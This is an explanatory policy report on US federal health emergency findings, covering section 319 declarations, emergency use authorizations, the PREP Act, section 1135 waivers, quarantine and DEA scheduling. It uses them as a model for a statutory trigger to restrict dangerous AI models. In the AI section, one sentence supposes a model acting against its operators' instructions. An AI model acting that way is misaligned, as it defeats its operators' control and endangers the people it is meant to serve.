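# US public health emergency determinations as a model for AI emergencies

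## What an emergency determination is

An emergency determination is a government official's formal finding that conditions described in a statute exist. In the United States, such a finding gives officials legal powers they do not ordinarily have. Federal health law provides for several kinds, covering events as different as hurricanes, pandemics and nerve-agent attacks. In a routine example on 13 October 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, determined that Hurricane Isaias had caused public health emergencies in Florida and Alabama. His department announced the finding the next day (HHS, 2026).

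Officials need such findings because the Constitution gives the President no general emergency powers. The President must usually get them from Congress, as Elsea, Sykes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service. Congress has scattered these powers across federal statutes. For most of them, the statute describes a condition and names an official who may find that the condition exists. After that finding, officials may take actions that were previously unlawful, such as spending from a reserved fund, suspending a billing rule for hospitals, letting doctors use an unapproved vaccine, or shielding the vaccine's manufacturer from lawsuits.

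### Determination and declaration

A determination is a finding, and a declaration is the legal act, based on that finding, that makes the powers or protections available. Kennedy made his hurricane finding under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the general public health emergency provision, where one document serves as both the determination and the declaration. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *FAQs* on the end of the COVID-19 emergency note that people also call a section 319 determination a declaration.

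Other statutes separate the determination from the declaration. During an emergency, FDA may issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which permits the use of an unapproved medical product or the unapproved use of an approved one. FDA can do this only after one official has made a determination and the HHS Secretary, who may be in a different department from that official, has made a declaration based on it. On 15 July 2026 the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, determined that US forces faced a military emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or certain other life-threatening agents. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) is based on that determination.

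HHS did not have to respond with a declaration. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the HHS Secretary "may" make a declaration once a determination exists. After a military determination, the Secretary has 45 days to decide whether to make one. Another department's determination therefore gives FDA no new power until HHS makes a declaration.

### Four findings in health law

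The table compares four findings, three of which concern countermeasures (drugs, vaccines, tests or devices used against a health threat). The PREP Act is the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, and DHS is the Department of Homeland Security.

| Finding | Who decides | What the official must find | Can it precede harm? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 declaration | HHS Secretary, after consulting public health officials | A disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or one otherwise exists | To a degree: the emergency must exist, but the Secretary may find one before an outbreak or a hurricane's landfall | Grants, contracts and investigations; relief from reporting deadlines; access to an emergency fund if it holds money |
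| EUA determination and declaration | HHS, DHS or Defense Secretary determines; HHS Secretary declares | An actual or potential emergency, or a material threat, involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent (military findings can cover some other agents) | Yes, on a "significant potential" | FDA may authorize unapproved products or uses |
| PREP Act declaration | HHS Secretary | A threat to health is a public health emergency, or there is a credible risk that it will become one | Yes, on a "credible risk" | Makers, distributors and givers of countermeasures gain immunity from most lawsuits |
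| Material threat determination | DHS Secretary; HHS Secretary then judges the need for countermeasures | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the US population enough to affect national security | Yes, before any attack | HHS may buy countermeasures for the national stockpile; the finding can also support an EUA declaration |

These findings are legally separate. A section 319 declaration does not enable FDA to issue EUAs. FDA's *Summary of Process for EUA Issuance* makes this clear, using the COVID-19 declaration of 31 January 2020 as its example. Immunity under the PREP Act does not require a section 319 declaration either. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page describes a PREP Act declaration as "distinct from, and not dependent on" the other two. However, the Secretary can write a PREP Act declaration so that immunity begins only when some other emergency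 declaration does, according to *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* from ASPR, the HHS office for preparedness and response.

The confusion dates from when the HHS Secretary had to make a formal section 319 determination before declaring that circumstances justified an EUA. Congress removed that requirement in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Reauthorization Act of 2013, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization*.

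COVID-19 shows that these findings are separate, because they began close together but are ending years apart. HHS declared the section 319 emergency on 31 January 2020 and made its EUA determination on 4 February. The EUAs continued after the section 319 emergency ended on 11 May 2023. Two months earlier, the Secretary had amended the EUA determination to cover a significant potential for an emergency as well as an actual one, and according to FDA, COVID-19 still met that test. The Secretary determined on 29 June 2026 that circumstances no longer justified emergency use, but this did not take effect immediately. The three declarations for tests, respirators and other devices end on 26 December 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). The one for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027, according to its *Termination of Declaration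 Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the liability shield to 31 December 2029.

Separate findings let Congress set a separate threshold for each consequence, but the thresholds do not rise with the stakes. A section 319 declaration, whose direct effects are mostly grants, contracts and studies, requires an existing emergency. A PREP Act declaration takes away most injured people's right to sue, yet it can rest on a credible risk of a future emergency. The difference is probably due to the purpose of the PREP Act finding. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must weigh the desirability of encouraging companies to develop and make the countermeasure when considering a declaration. A company deciding whether to develop a vaccine wants to know its liability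 before the outbreak, so a promise of immunity that came only afterwards would be of little use.

Thresholds vary even within section 319. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary may draw on the Public Health Emergency Fund after finding only a "significant potential" for an emergency, but the provision for the main declaration does not include that wording.

A finding about potential can be broad. In August 2025 the HHS Secretary found a significant potential for an emergency involving New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae feed on the living flesh of animals. This allowed FDA to authorize animal drugs against it. In July 2024 the Secretary widened a 2013 determination about the H7N9 influenza strain to cover all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential. The wider determination includes viruses that are still emerging and does not depend on any one outbreak.

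Congress also requires reports on these determinations. The Secretary must notify Congress of a section 319 determination within 48 hours. After a PREP Act declaration, the Secretary has 30 days to send Congress a report explaining the reasons for it. For material threats, the U.S. Code requires prompt notice of each determination and a list of all current ones by 15 March each year. A section 319 determination lapses after 90 days unless it is renewed. An EUA declaration has no 90-day limit and generally lasts until the Secretary ends it.

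### The two presidential routes

The President can make emergency declarations too, and some health powers need one of these as well as a section 319 declaration.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a President declares a national emergency. Congress passed it to limit presidential emergency powers, but left the term "national emergency" undefined. The President must name the statutory powers to be used, publish the declaration and send it to Congress. The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, though that would probably take a two-thirds majority in each house to overcome a veto. Elsea and colleagues identified 117 sections of the U.S. Code that a declaration could activate. They also counted 36 national emergencies in effect in July 2020. Presidents had renewed some of these for decades, so the yearly deadline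 has been a weak limit.

The Stafford Act deals with disasters that exceed what states can handle. ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary* describes the Act's two categories. A "major disaster" is a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion that does severe enough damage. The "emergency" category is broader, and requires only that the President determine that states need federal help to save lives, to protect property or public health and safety, or to avert a catastrophe. Ordinarily a governor or the chief executive of an Indian tribe must ask for a declaration first, whereas the HHS Secretary can make a section 319 declaration without a request.

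Section 1135 of the Social Security Act contains the best-known health power that requires two declarations. It lets the HHS Secretary waive certain rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, so that hospitals can treat patients in an emergency and still be paid. The Secretary can use it only when a section 319 declaration and a presidential declaration under either Act are both in force. In 2020 the section 319 declaration for COVID-19 came on 31 January and the presidential declarations on 13 March, so the Secretary lacked the waiver power for the first six weeks. Even with both declarations in force, according to ASPR, hospitals have in the past asked for specific waivers, and the agency that runs Medicare has generally decided case by case.

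### Findings about AI systems

An equivalent AI finding would be a formal government determination that an AI system is dangerous enough to justify emergency measures. As of December 2026, no federal statute appears to provide for one. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two models made by Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that has not become law, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after finding that a defined kind of incident had occurred.

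Existing emergency statutes do not fill the gap. A material threat determination must concern a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent. An AI model is not such an agent, though it might help someone make one. Section 319 is looser, since the Secretary may find that a public health emergency "otherwise exists". If an AI system disabled hospitals across a region, the Secretary could plausibly declare an emergency there. The declaration would give the hospitals money and flexibility, but it would give nobody authority over the AI system. A President could probably declare a national emergency over AI, because "national emergency" has no definition, but the declaration would make available only powers that Congress has already written for other purposes.

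Health law is still a natural comparison, because health officials face much the same difficulty that an official judging an AI system would. The official who signs the finding seldom has the expertise to understand the evidence, so Congress has built in expert advice. Before FDA authorizes a product for emergency use, for example, the law calls for consultation with the heads of ASPR, the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as far as circumstances allow. The evidence is also likely to be incomplete, so the legal test under the U.S. Code is whether it is "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective", based on all the scientific evidence available, with data from controlled trials only if they exist. The statutes also use phrases such as "significant potential" and "credible risk" because the harm can be complete before officials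 are certain of it. An official deciding whether a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is too dangerous to leave running would have test results that only specialists can interpret, no settled way to predict the model's behavior outside the tests, and possibly little time.

The two kinds of finding are less alike in their effects. Health findings mostly permit or pay for things. The EUA provision does not let the Secretary require anyone to carry out an activity that an authorization has made lawful, so a company can decline to sell its product for emergency use. HHS can compel isolation and quarantine, but ASPR lists this among the powers the Secretary can use without a section 319 declaration. An AI finding would probably be used to restrict or shut down a product over the objections of its maker, which would hold much of the evidence. Congress left EUA decisions to agency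 discretion and barred courts from reviewing PREP Act declarations. So little review would be harder to justify for an order that shuts down a company's main product.

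## How the Health Secretary finds an emergency under section 319

Section 319(a) of the Public Health Service Act lets the HHS Secretary determine that a public health emergency exists but does not define the term. The Secretary therefore decides both what counts as an emergency and whether one exists. Congress enacted the first version of the provision in 1983, replaced it in 2000 and amended it in 2002, according to notes in the 2010 edition of the U.S. Code.

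### The text of section 319(a)

Under the current text of section 319, 42 U.S.C. 247d(a), the Secretary may determine either that "a disease or disorder presents a public health emergency" or that a public health emergency "otherwise exists". The text gives significant outbreaks of infectious disease and bioterrorist attacks as examples of the second. Hurricanes and wildfires are neither diseases nor disorders, so declarations about them have to rest on the second finding, although they don't resemble either example. Both findings make the same powers available.

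Before making a finding, the Secretary must consult "such public health officials as may be necessary". The Secretary chooses the officials, who need not agree with the finding or put their advice in writing, and HHS does not have to name them.

A declaration lasts 90 days unless the Secretary ends it sooner. The Secretary can renew it "on the basis of the same or additional facts", so conditions need not have changed. Congress set no limit on the number of renewals, so an emergency can last for years if the Secretary keeps renewing it every 90 days, as has happened with opioids since 2017.

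The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours of making or renewing a declaration. The notice does not have to contain evidence, and the declaration is already in force when it arrives. Section 319 gives Congress no special procedure for ending a declaration, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to do so. HHS must also keep other agencies informed, including DHS, the Justice Department and the FBI, according to ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration*.

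### What the text leaves out

The American Action Forum's *Primer* (2022), a think tank's guide to these declarations, notes that no law or rule defines a public health emergency for this purpose or sets a threshold of urgency or severity. Section 319(a) sets no minimum number of deaths, rate of spread or share of hospitals out of action. It also does not specify what evidence the Secretary must have or how strong it must be, and it has no equivalent of the "reasonable to believe" test for emergency use authorizations (EUAs).

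The Secretary also has no duty to give reasons for finding an emergency, although section 319 requires them for a much smaller decision. During an emergency the Secretary can waive the Paperwork Reduction Act, which ordinarily makes agencies get approval before they collect information from the public. HHS must then post a brief justification on its website, with the waiver's expected length and the offices it covers. A Secretary who extends a reporting deadline must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

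HHS has defined "public health emergency" in a regulation, but only for its quarantine powers over communicable disease. The regulation gives five alternative definitions, which the Texas Attorney General quoted in a legal challenge. One depends on the judgment of the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and three depend on the World Health Organization (WHO). The fifth covers any communicable disease event that the Secretary has described in a section 319(a) declaration, but section 319 itself does not define the term. Texas, Oklahoma and other states petitioned HHS in 2022 to delete the WHO definitions. HHS refused, and a federal judge dismissed the resulting suit in August 2023 (*Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2023).

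Many states have at least a partial definition of an emergency. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, scholars at Johns Hopkins and Georgetown universities drafted a model emergency health law. *The Opioid Epidemic and the Future of Public Health Emergencies* (Wetter, Hodge and colleagues, 2019) reports that almost all states have adopted it in some form. The model law ties an emergency to an imminent threat from causes such as bioterrorism or an infectious agent, and to a "high probability" of death, disability or future harm. A governor still has to judge what counts as a high probability, but a critic can at least ask whether the cause and the harm fit the definition.

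### Whether courts can review a determination

Section 319, unlike the PREP Act, does not bar judicial review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court can usually set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or breaks the law. The APA exempts decisions that Congress has committed to an agency's discretion. Courts have applied this exemption where a statute gives them no standard to judge by, and section 319 comes close to that because it does not define "public health emergency". A court could more easily enforce the definite parts of section 319(a), for instance by ruling that a declaration had lapsed after 90 days without a renewal.

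A challenger must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the determination caused and that a court could remedy. This is hard to show because a section 319 determination does not itself order anyone to do anything. In *Perez v. Becerra*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a couple without a lawyer who wanted to avoid COVID-19 vaccination asked the court, among other things, to restrict HHS's authority over public health emergencies. HHS asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the couple lacked standing. No court appears to have struck down a section 319 determination.

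Judges have been much more willing to overturn what agencies do during an emergency. LeClercq (2023), in *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, collected 51 lower federal court decisions that reviewed pandemic measures under the APA between September 2020 and July 2021. Judges ruled against the agency in nearly 63% of them. They had deferred to agencies far more after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the 2008 financial crisis. LeClercq argues that agencies lost because they often acted on presidential orders and agendas instead of their own expert judgment, and then failed to justify their reasoning or their haste. In one example, the Small Business Administration tried to keep bankrupt businesses out of a pandemic loan programme.

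The 63% figure covers only measures challenged in court, and people tend to sue over the measures that look weakest, so it is not the share of all pandemic measures that were unlawful. It also concerns how agencies responded to the pandemic, not whether the Secretary was right to find an emergency. Still, it suggests that the lack of review of the initial finding matters less when courts examine each later step that hurts somebody.

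### Who prepares the decision

Section 319 does not prescribe how HHS should prepare a determination. ASPR probably does much of the preparation. The Secretary widened the influenza determination in 2024 at ASPR's request, according to HHS's *Declaration of Emergency Pursuant to the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. That determination supports EUAs and was not made under section 319, but ASPR also announces section 319 declarations and keeps the public list of them.

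State and local officials or the President can prompt a declaration. ASPR encourages officials who want one to work with HHS's regional emergency coordinator, who can help with the request. A state does not have to declare its own emergency, but doing so may affect the Secretary's decision, according to *Public Health Service Act, Section 319* (2012), a fact sheet from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials. In October 2017, as Wetter and colleagues recount, President Trump directed the acting Secretary, Eric Hargan, to declare the opioid emergency.

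### What Secretaries have declared

Most declarations concern the weather. The table counts the entries on ASPR's list from January 2020 to 7 August 2026. The Secretary often signs a separate document for each state as a storm moves, so one disaster can account for several entries. Hurricane Helene led to four new determinations in September 2024.

| Cause | New, 2020–2024 | New, January 2025 to 7 August 2026 | Renewals, January 2025 to 7 August 2026 |
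|---|---|---|---|
| Storms, floods and typhoons | 21 | 5 | 4 |
| Wildfires | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Infectious disease | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drugs (opioids) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 7 | 10 |

The two disease emergencies on the list are COVID-19, declared in January 2020, and mpox, declared in August 2022. The list includes no new disease emergency in the four years since.

The 90-day limit seems to work fairly well for natural disasters. Five of the seven new declarations since January 2025 had reached the limit by August 2026, and the Secretary renewed two and let three end. But the Secretary has renewed the opioid declaration every three months.

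### The Hawaii storms of March 2026

Severe storms caused floods and landslides in Hawaii from 10 to 24 March 2026. The President had approved a major disaster declaration by 15 April (Office of the Governor of Hawaii, *FEMA Affirms Presidential Major Disaster Declaration For Hawai‘i*, 2026). Kennedy signed the section 319 determination on 21 April, six weeks after the storms began.

The document HHS (2026) published is one sentence of about 80 words. It identifies the storms, their dates and the state, cites section 319, and records that Kennedy consulted public health officials "as necessary" and found that an emergency "exists and has existed since March 10". It does not give the number of injured, describe damage to hospitals, name the officials consulted or specify which of the two statutory findings Kennedy was making.

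Section 319(a) does not mention retroactive findings. The Secretary backdates them because section 1135 waivers of Medicare and Medicaid rules may, under ASPR's guidance, apply from the start of the emergency period. ASPR's *HHS Declares Public Health Emergency for Hawaii following Recent Severe Weather* (2026) gives flexibility for Medicare and Medicaid providers as the declaration's purpose and dates it from 10 March. A hospital that broke a billing or staffing rule in mid-March to keep treating patients could therefore still be paid.

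Kennedy has renewed the declaration twice. The first renewal took effect on 8 June, though HHS (2026) misprints the year as 2006. Kennedy signed the second on 4 September, and HHS (2026) gives its effective date as 6 September. These dates fall at exact 90-day intervals from 10 March. Under the statute, the 90 days begin on the date the Secretary makes the determination, which would have put the first deadline in July. HHS evidently counts from the backdated start, a stricter reading that makes the first deadline six weeks earlier.

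The renewals use almost the same wording as the original determination. They refer to the "continued consequences" of the storms without describing any. The second renewal runs to about 5 December 2026, more than eight months after the storms ended. Hawaii's hospitals may well have needed help for that long, but the signed documents don't show whether they did.

### Hurricane Isaias in October 2026

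Hurricane Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida, on the night of 9 October with winds of 110 miles an hour, according to News From The States' *Hurricane Isaias brings wind, water and destruction* (2026). The President declared emergencies for Florida and Alabama the same day, and Kennedy made the section 319 determinations on 13 October. HHS backdated the emergency to 6 October in Florida and 7 October in Alabama.

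Both emergencies therefore legally began before the hurricane arrived. That fits ASPR's reading of the statute, which holds that needs arising before a storm can be an actual emergency, not just a potential one. Hospitals and nursing homes may have to move patients days before landfall, and dialysis patients may need treatment early. The distinction between actual and potential is slight here, since those needs exist only because people expect the storm. But ASPR's reading lets the Secretary act early, as in October 2024, when the Florida declaration for Hurricane Milton came a day before landfall.

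In both the Hawaii and Isaias cases, the President had already declared an emergency or disaster before Kennedy acted. The Health Secretary declares emergencies for storms mostly because the Medicare waivers require declarations from both the President and the Secretary. The President's earlier decision roughly filters out less serious events, so the lack of a definition in section 319 causes little trouble in these cases.

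### Arguments over wide discretion

The range of events the term has covered is the strongest evidence for leaving it open. ASPR's list includes an earthquake in Puerto Rico and the January 2009 presidential inauguration, in an entry dated four days before the ceremony. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Secretary found emergencies in Utah and Colorado, which were far from the storm but had presumably taken in evacuees. If Congress had listed qualifying events when it last revised the wording, in 2002, it would probably have missed some of these.

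Supporters of discretion also point to speed and expertise. LeClercq, who favours judicial review, gives the standard argument that agencies know more than judges about crises and can respond faster. A Secretary who had to compile a full record before each finding might sign too late for a hospital deciding whether to evacuate. This argument is weaker against a requirement to give written reasons. Kennedy signed the Hawaii determination six weeks after the storms began and could have added a page of explanation without delaying anyone. Since HHS backdates its findings, a few days' delay in signing may do a hospital little harm if it trusts that the waiver will come.

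Critics worry more about overuse. Haffajee, Mello and Parmet (2014), in *What Is (or Isn't) a Public Health "Emergency"?*, responded to a Massachusetts governor's decision to declare opioid addiction an emergency. They drew three conditions from the spirit of state emergency laws: the situation is urgent, the possible harm is calamitous, and ordinary procedures cannot avoid it. They argued that officials who ignore these conditions risk losing public trust, especially if their orders restrict individuals or private businesses. *Public Health Emergencies* similarly argues that if officials call long-standing problems such as obesity emergencies, people will take less notice when a fast-spreading new disease appears.

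Wetter and colleagues defended the federal opioid declaration, noting that officials had declared emergencies over far less serious threats. Oakland had declared one over a shortage of medical cannabis, and Seattle had declared one over homelessness. But Wetter and colleagues too wanted clearer criteria, because overusing declarations could exhaust emergency resources and lead to unwarranted uses of power. They proposed ten criteria, including urgency, severity, whether deaths are rising above historic lows, and whether emergency measures are likely to work. They meant officials to weigh the criteria together, so two Secretaries could apply them to the same hard case and disagree.

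Leaving "public health emergency" undefined also makes political use hard to detect. A Secretary could declare an emergency to please a President or an important state, or refuse one to an opponent's state, and the one-sentence document would not show the motive. A governor who was refused would have no statutory standard to cite in court. The Hawaii and Isaias declarations show no sign of political motives. A Secretary has little reason to misuse a declaration that mainly relaxes billing rules, but the temptation would grow if the finding carried more power.

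### Whether an AI trigger should be defined

Hospitals affected by a section 319 declaration generally want it, but an AI emergency finding could target a single company that opposes it. The company would have standing to sue immediately, and its lawyers would ask what test the official had applied. If Congress had copied section 319 without defining an emergency, the government could cite only the official's own judgment.

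A court might then decide that it had no standard to apply and leave the company without a remedy, or it might decide that Congress had not clearly granted such a large power. The Supreme Court took the second view in January 2022, when it considered a federal workplace rule that required large employers to impose COVID-19 vaccination, or masks and testing. As LeClercq recounts, the majority objected that the rule would greatly expand the agency's authority "without clear congressional authorization". An undefined trigger could therefore harm the government as well as the company, because a judge might suspend the order while the danger was still present.

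Several companies sell models of similar ability, and an official might act against one and spare its rival. There could be a good reason, such as the first company having weaker safeguards or its model having been stolen, but without a published standard and written reasons, nobody outside the government could tell that from favouritism. An official could also threaten a finding to win concessions on an unrelated matter.

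A definition limited to weapons development and cyberattacks would not cover a danger that nobody had thought of, and one based on test scores or computing power would probably be out of date within a few years. Congress could avoid much of this by defining the harm rather than the technology. The official might have to find credible evidence that a particular model could kill people or disable essential services on a stated scale, and that ordinary procedures could not prevent it in time. This test would adapt the conditions of Haffajee and colleagues, and it would apply equally to a model that was misused, stolen or acting against its operators' instructions.

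Congress could keep an "otherwise exists" clause for unforeseen cases, on tighter terms. An order under it might last a week instead of 90 days, and renewal might require new evidence, whereas section 319 allows renewal on the same facts. The official could give the company brief reasons with the order and publish a full statement a few days later, leaving out dangerous technical details. Congress should not allow AI orders to be backdated at all. Under section 319, backdating lets hospitals collect payment for care they have already given, but a backdated AI order could penalize a company for running a model when doing so was still lawful.

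## The powers a section 319 declaration opens

Once the Secretary signs a section 319 declaration, HHS can use the powers in section 319 itself and others in other federal laws. Elsea and colleagues found that, in July 2020, such a declaration could activate 16 sections of the U.S. Code, compared with 117 for a presidential declaration of national emergency. The count of 16 excludes provisions that Congress wrote only for COVID-19. Nearly all of the 16 let officials spend money, move staff or relax a rule.

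### Powers by kind

The table sorts the main powers on ASPR's list and gives one example of each kind.

| Kind of power | What the declaration allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and contracts | HHS may pay for a response or for studies of the disease | A health department with an emergency award can ask for HHS staff and supplies in place of part of the money |
| Waived rules | Agencies may relax conditions on grants, drug distribution and public health insurance | Distributors can ship medicines needed for the emergency without the usual tracing records |
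| Staffing | HHS may hire without the normal competition, and states may redeploy staff whom federal programmes pay for | A governor can ask to move employees of a federally funded clinic to the emergency for a time |
| Data collection | HHS may extend reporting deadlines and skip the usual approval for voluntary surveys | CDC can send a questionnaire to patients in an outbreak at once |
| Telemedicine prescribing | HHS, with the agreement of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), may let doctors prescribe controlled drugs remotely | During COVID-19, doctors could prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, to patients they had never met in person |
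| Reserve funds | HHS and CDC may draw on two emergency funds, if Congress has put money in them | HHS used the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund in early 2020 against COVID-19 |

Some of these powers add little. ASPR notes that the Secretary may have other authority to make grants, sign contracts, support studies and hire temporary staff without a declaration. Other powers solve one narrow problem. For instance, Medicare's payment rate for many drugs that doctors administer is based on average sales prices from two quarters earlier. If a shortage pushes the price up, the rate can fall below what a clinic pays. During a declared emergency in which the drug is demonstrably hard to get, the Secretary may use the wholesale price until the average catches up.

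Very few of the powers bind anyone outside government, and those that do mostly concern information. Elsea and colleagues list two such powers. The Secretary can require makers of certain medical devices to give notice if they stop or interrupt production in a way likely to disrupt supply, and can require registered drug manufacturers to report how much of each drug they have made. Neither power lets the Secretary order a company to make more of a product or to stop making it.

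### How a section 1135 waiver works

A hospital must meet detailed federal conditions to receive Medicare payments, and a disaster can force it to break them. It may have to treat patients in a building that Medicare has not certified, or rely on doctors licensed in another state. Congress added section 1135 to the Social Security Act in June 2002 and made it effective from 11 September 2001. The section's purpose, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Authority to waive requirements during national emergencies*, is to keep enough care available to people in Medicare, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, and to pay providers who act in good faith but cannot comply with every rule.

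The 2026 wildfires in Washington State show the sequence. They began on 1 August, and a federal disaster declaration followed on 4 August, according to Noridian's *Public Health Emergency (PHE) Declared for Wildfires in the State of Washington* (2026), a notice from a Medicare contractor. The next day the state's hospital association, WSHA (2026), asked Kennedy to grant the state's request for a section 319 declaration. One hospital had evacuated its patients to others nearby, and hospitals that were still open were using beds and staff for residents of small care homes who did not need acute care. The association also listed the requirements it wanted waived, beginning with Medicare's conditions of participation.

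Kennedy made the declaration on 7 August. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services announced its waivers on 10 August and made them retroactive to 1 August, the first day of the fires (CMS, 2026). The hospitals therefore waited nine days for legal cover, but it applied to that period too.

After the declarations, the Secretary must notify Congress at least two days before using section 1135 to issue waivers. In the notice, the Secretary must identify the rules, providers, area and period involved, and certify that the waiver is necessary. Congress therefore requires more explanation for a waiver than for the emergency finding it depends on.

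A hospital usually still has to apply for a waiver. CMS's *Current emergencies* says the agency takes requests through a web portal and generally decides them one at a time. CMS can also issue blanket waivers covering every provider of a given type in the area, as it did for Hurricane Isaias. States apply too. After the 2026 Hawaii floods, CMS sent the state a letter answering each of its requests separately, one of several such letters in *Federal disaster resources*.

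The waivers are limited. CMS can move a deadline but cannot abolish it. A licensing waiver lets Medicare pay a doctor from another state, but the state where the patient is located still decides whether that doctor may practise there. Fraud can still be punished while a waiver is in effect.

Two kinds of waiver directly affect patients' rights. The first relaxes the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA), which requires a hospital to examine anyone who comes to its emergency department and stabilize them before a transfer. With a waiver, the hospital may send people elsewhere for the examination under a state emergency plan, or transfer an unstable patient if the disaster makes that necessary. The second suspends penalties under parts of the federal medical privacy rule, so that staff may, for example, speak to a patient's relatives without the patient's agreement. Neither waiver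 protects a hospital that discriminates by ability to pay.

An ordinary waiver ends when either of the two declarations ends, or 60 days after publication if that comes sooner. The Secretary can extend it by up to 60 days at a time. Privacy waivers last only 72 hours from when a hospital starts its disaster protocol, and EMTALA waivers have the same limit except in a pandemic. The U.S. Code requires a hospital to return to the full privacy rules even for patients admitted during those 72 hours who are still there. Congress gave the shortest terms to the waivers under which patients lose the most, which is a more careful design than the single 90-day term for every section 319 declaration.

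Within a year after the emergency ends, the Secretary must report to Congress on how the waivers worked, as ASPR's *Section 1135 Waivers* explains. Section 319 requires no such evaluation of the declaration.

### What HHS can do without a declaration

Much of what the public would recognize as an emergency response needs no section 319 declaration. According to ASPR, the Secretary can do all of the following without one:

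- send medicines and equipment from the Strategic National Stockpile
- activate the National Disaster Medical System, which supplies medical teams, and the uniformed officers of the Public Health Service
- isolate or quarantine people, under a separate law
- help states control an epidemic, and support research into its cause and treatment
- exempt a person from the rules on handling dangerous pathogens for 30 days, renewable once, so that they can help with the response
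- draw on either reserve fund after finding a significant potential for an emergency, which for the infectious disease fund must also be imminent

ASPR had staff in place before Hurricane Isaias came ashore, but Kennedy did not make the section 319 determinations until 13 October. According to HHS's announcement, ASPR also gave states data on how many Medicare patients in each area relied on electrical medical equipment or dialysis. The section 319 declaration then gave hospitals relief from billing and staffing rules. The declaration's date is therefore a poor guide to when the federal response began.

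### Quarantine and the limits of section 361

Federal health officials can also compel people, but their power to do so comes from other laws, and a section 319 declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it. Section 361 of the 1944 Public Health Service Act authorizes regulations that officials judge necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines, and CDC exercises this power. Officials may detain people only for diseases that the President has listed by executive order. To detain someone already inside the country, they must reasonably believe that the person is infected.

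CDC tested the limits of section 361 during COVID-19. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes with federal support or federally backed loans. When that ban expired, CDC imposed its own on all rented homes nationwide. Violators faced fines of up to $250,000 and up to a year in jail. CDC reasoned that evicted tenants might move to another state and carry the virus there. It extended the ban several times, let it expire on 31 July 2021, and three days later imposed a slightly narrower one for counties with high transmission.

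Landlords' groups from Alabama and Georgia had won in a trial court, which put its ruling on hold during the government's appeal. The Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) lifted that hold on 26 August, which ended the ban. The majority relied on the second sentence of section 361(a), which gives examples of permitted measures: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles. These all act on the disease itself, whereas an eviction ban affects it only indirectly, depending on which tenants would otherwise move, where they would go and whether they would be infected.

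The majority added that even if the text had been unclear, Congress would have had to clearly grant a power of such economic and political weight. The ban covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The majority asked whether the government's reading would also let CDC order free grocery deliveries for the sick or make companies give workers free computers.

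Three justices dissented. Justice Breyer pointed out that the list ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary", and that one of the drafters had described the sentence as adding to the agency's powers. Nobody disputed that CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. Congress had also cited section 361 when it extended CDC's ban for a month in December 2020. These are good arguments about the text, and the Supreme Court was acting on an emergency application, without full briefing or oral argument. But the majority's approach now applies to any agency that wants to take a large, unlisted step under an old emergency law.

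### Temporary drug scheduling

DEA holds a second coercive power. Under the Controlled Substances Act, it can place a drug in schedule I, the most restrictive class, for two years if it finds this "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety". It can add a third year if it has begun proceedings for permanent control. The drug must not already be on a schedule or have FDA approval. DEA must consider the history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health. It must also notify HHS, consider any comments, and publish a notice of intent at least 30 days before the order.

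In August 2026 DEA used this power against three synthetic opioids related to compounds in kratom, a plant that American shops sell as a stimulant and painkiller. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the agency notified HHS on 15 December 2025. HHS replied on 20 January that it had no objection and that there were no approved or pending drug applications for the three substances. DEA published its notice of intent on 6 July with a written analysis of the three factors. The order took effect on 26 August, more than eight months after DEA first notified HHS, although the procedure is meant for imminent hazards.

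In December HHS (2026) announced two further DEA orders, covering 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and the three opioids from the August order. Kratom contains small amounts of 7-OH, but manufacturers have sold concentrated 7-OH as tablets, gummies and drinks. The main order is due to take effect on 9 December 2026. The news site EconoTimes (2026) gives the limit as 1 milligram of 7-OH, of one of the related opioids, or of the two together, per gram of a solid or millilitre of a liquid. A second test compares the amount of these substances with that of mitragynine, kratom's main active compound. HHS says the limits separate enhanced products from the plant.

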